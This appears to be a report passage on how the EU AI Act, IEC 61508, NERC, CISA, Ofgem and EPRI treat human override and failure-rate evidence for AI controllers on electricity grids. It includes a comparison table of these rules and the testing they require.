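The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This is narrower than the description in *AI and Cyber Threat Intelligence Management in the Energy Sector*, which says the Act classifies AI in the energy sector as high-risk. A learned controller that only forecasts prices would probably fall outside the category, while one whose failure could endanger people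 or property may fall within it.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires that a person can disregard or override the output and can stop the system in a safe state. On a network, stopping safely therefore requires a working fallback. The Act also requires risk management, testing and technical documentation, but it sets no reaction time or maximum failure rate for the override. For critical infrastructure, the provider can assess its own compliance. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

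IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, requires much more specific evidence. An engineer must work out how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then show that the function is reliable enough to do so. At safety integrity level 2, a function that acts only occasionally fails once in every 100 to 1,000 times it is needed. The standard also covers how engineers design, check and maintain the function.

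The protective function can be a relay or an interlock, so the standard does not require a human override. The standard also lets a designer leave the learned controller out of the safety case if a separate function provides the protection. A function that compares one current with one limit is easier to assess than one that solves an optimisation problem using a model of the whole grid.

To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 100 demands, an engineer needs 299 independent tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The tests must also resemble the emergencies that the function will face.

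CISA's guidance recommends that operators have a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the return. It also recommends testing away from the live system, first on simple test equipment and later on realistic set-ups with real hardware. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that existing AI standards mostly concern office computing.

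*Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), by Great Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples of AI that nobody can fully test or explain, whereas engineers may be able to test conventional systems fully. This is an argument for putting the final check in a simple, separate layer. The guidance does not require such a layer; it describes good practice and creates no new law. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes further guidance on how to show that an AI system is fit for use. Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, recommends clear governance as autonomy increases.

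*United States.* Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026. It names Arizona as the only state that had opened a formal examination, but Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

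Power generators must still meet the standards of NERC, the body that oversees North American grid reliability. One of these, PRC-005, requires owners to show that they maintain and test their protection relays, the hardware that overrules controllers. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require owners to manage changes to critical systems. Mondaq notes that this may be difficult if an AI model changes often. It may be especially difficult for a controller that keeps learning on the live network, because the controller keeps changing.

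| Rule or guidance | Status | Means of override | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Required for high-risk systems | Testing and documentation, but no set failure rate |
| IEC 61508 | Standard, binding where a law or contract requires it | A safety function, where the risk calls for one | Required, with failure-rate targets |
| NERC PRC-005 | Mandatory for the equipment it covers | Covers existing protection relays | Maintenance and testing required |
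| CISA | Voluntary | Recommended | Testing recommended, with no pass mark |

AAIGF-E, an April 2026 framework for AI in the electric sector, is another checklist, with 111 controls in 11 domains. Its author's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, lists the five frameworks the controls map to, all of which concern cybersecurity or the management of AI risk. IEC 61508 is not among them. An owner could therefore match every control to those frameworks and still have no failure rate for the override.

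In August, EPRI (2026), a power-industry research institute, announced a project that may come closer to supplying the missing evidence. The project has more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. The planned outputs are a shared list of failure modes and levels of autonomy, an open-source assessment tool, and templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide. For a supervision layer, that evidence would have to include tests in which several controllers fail together.
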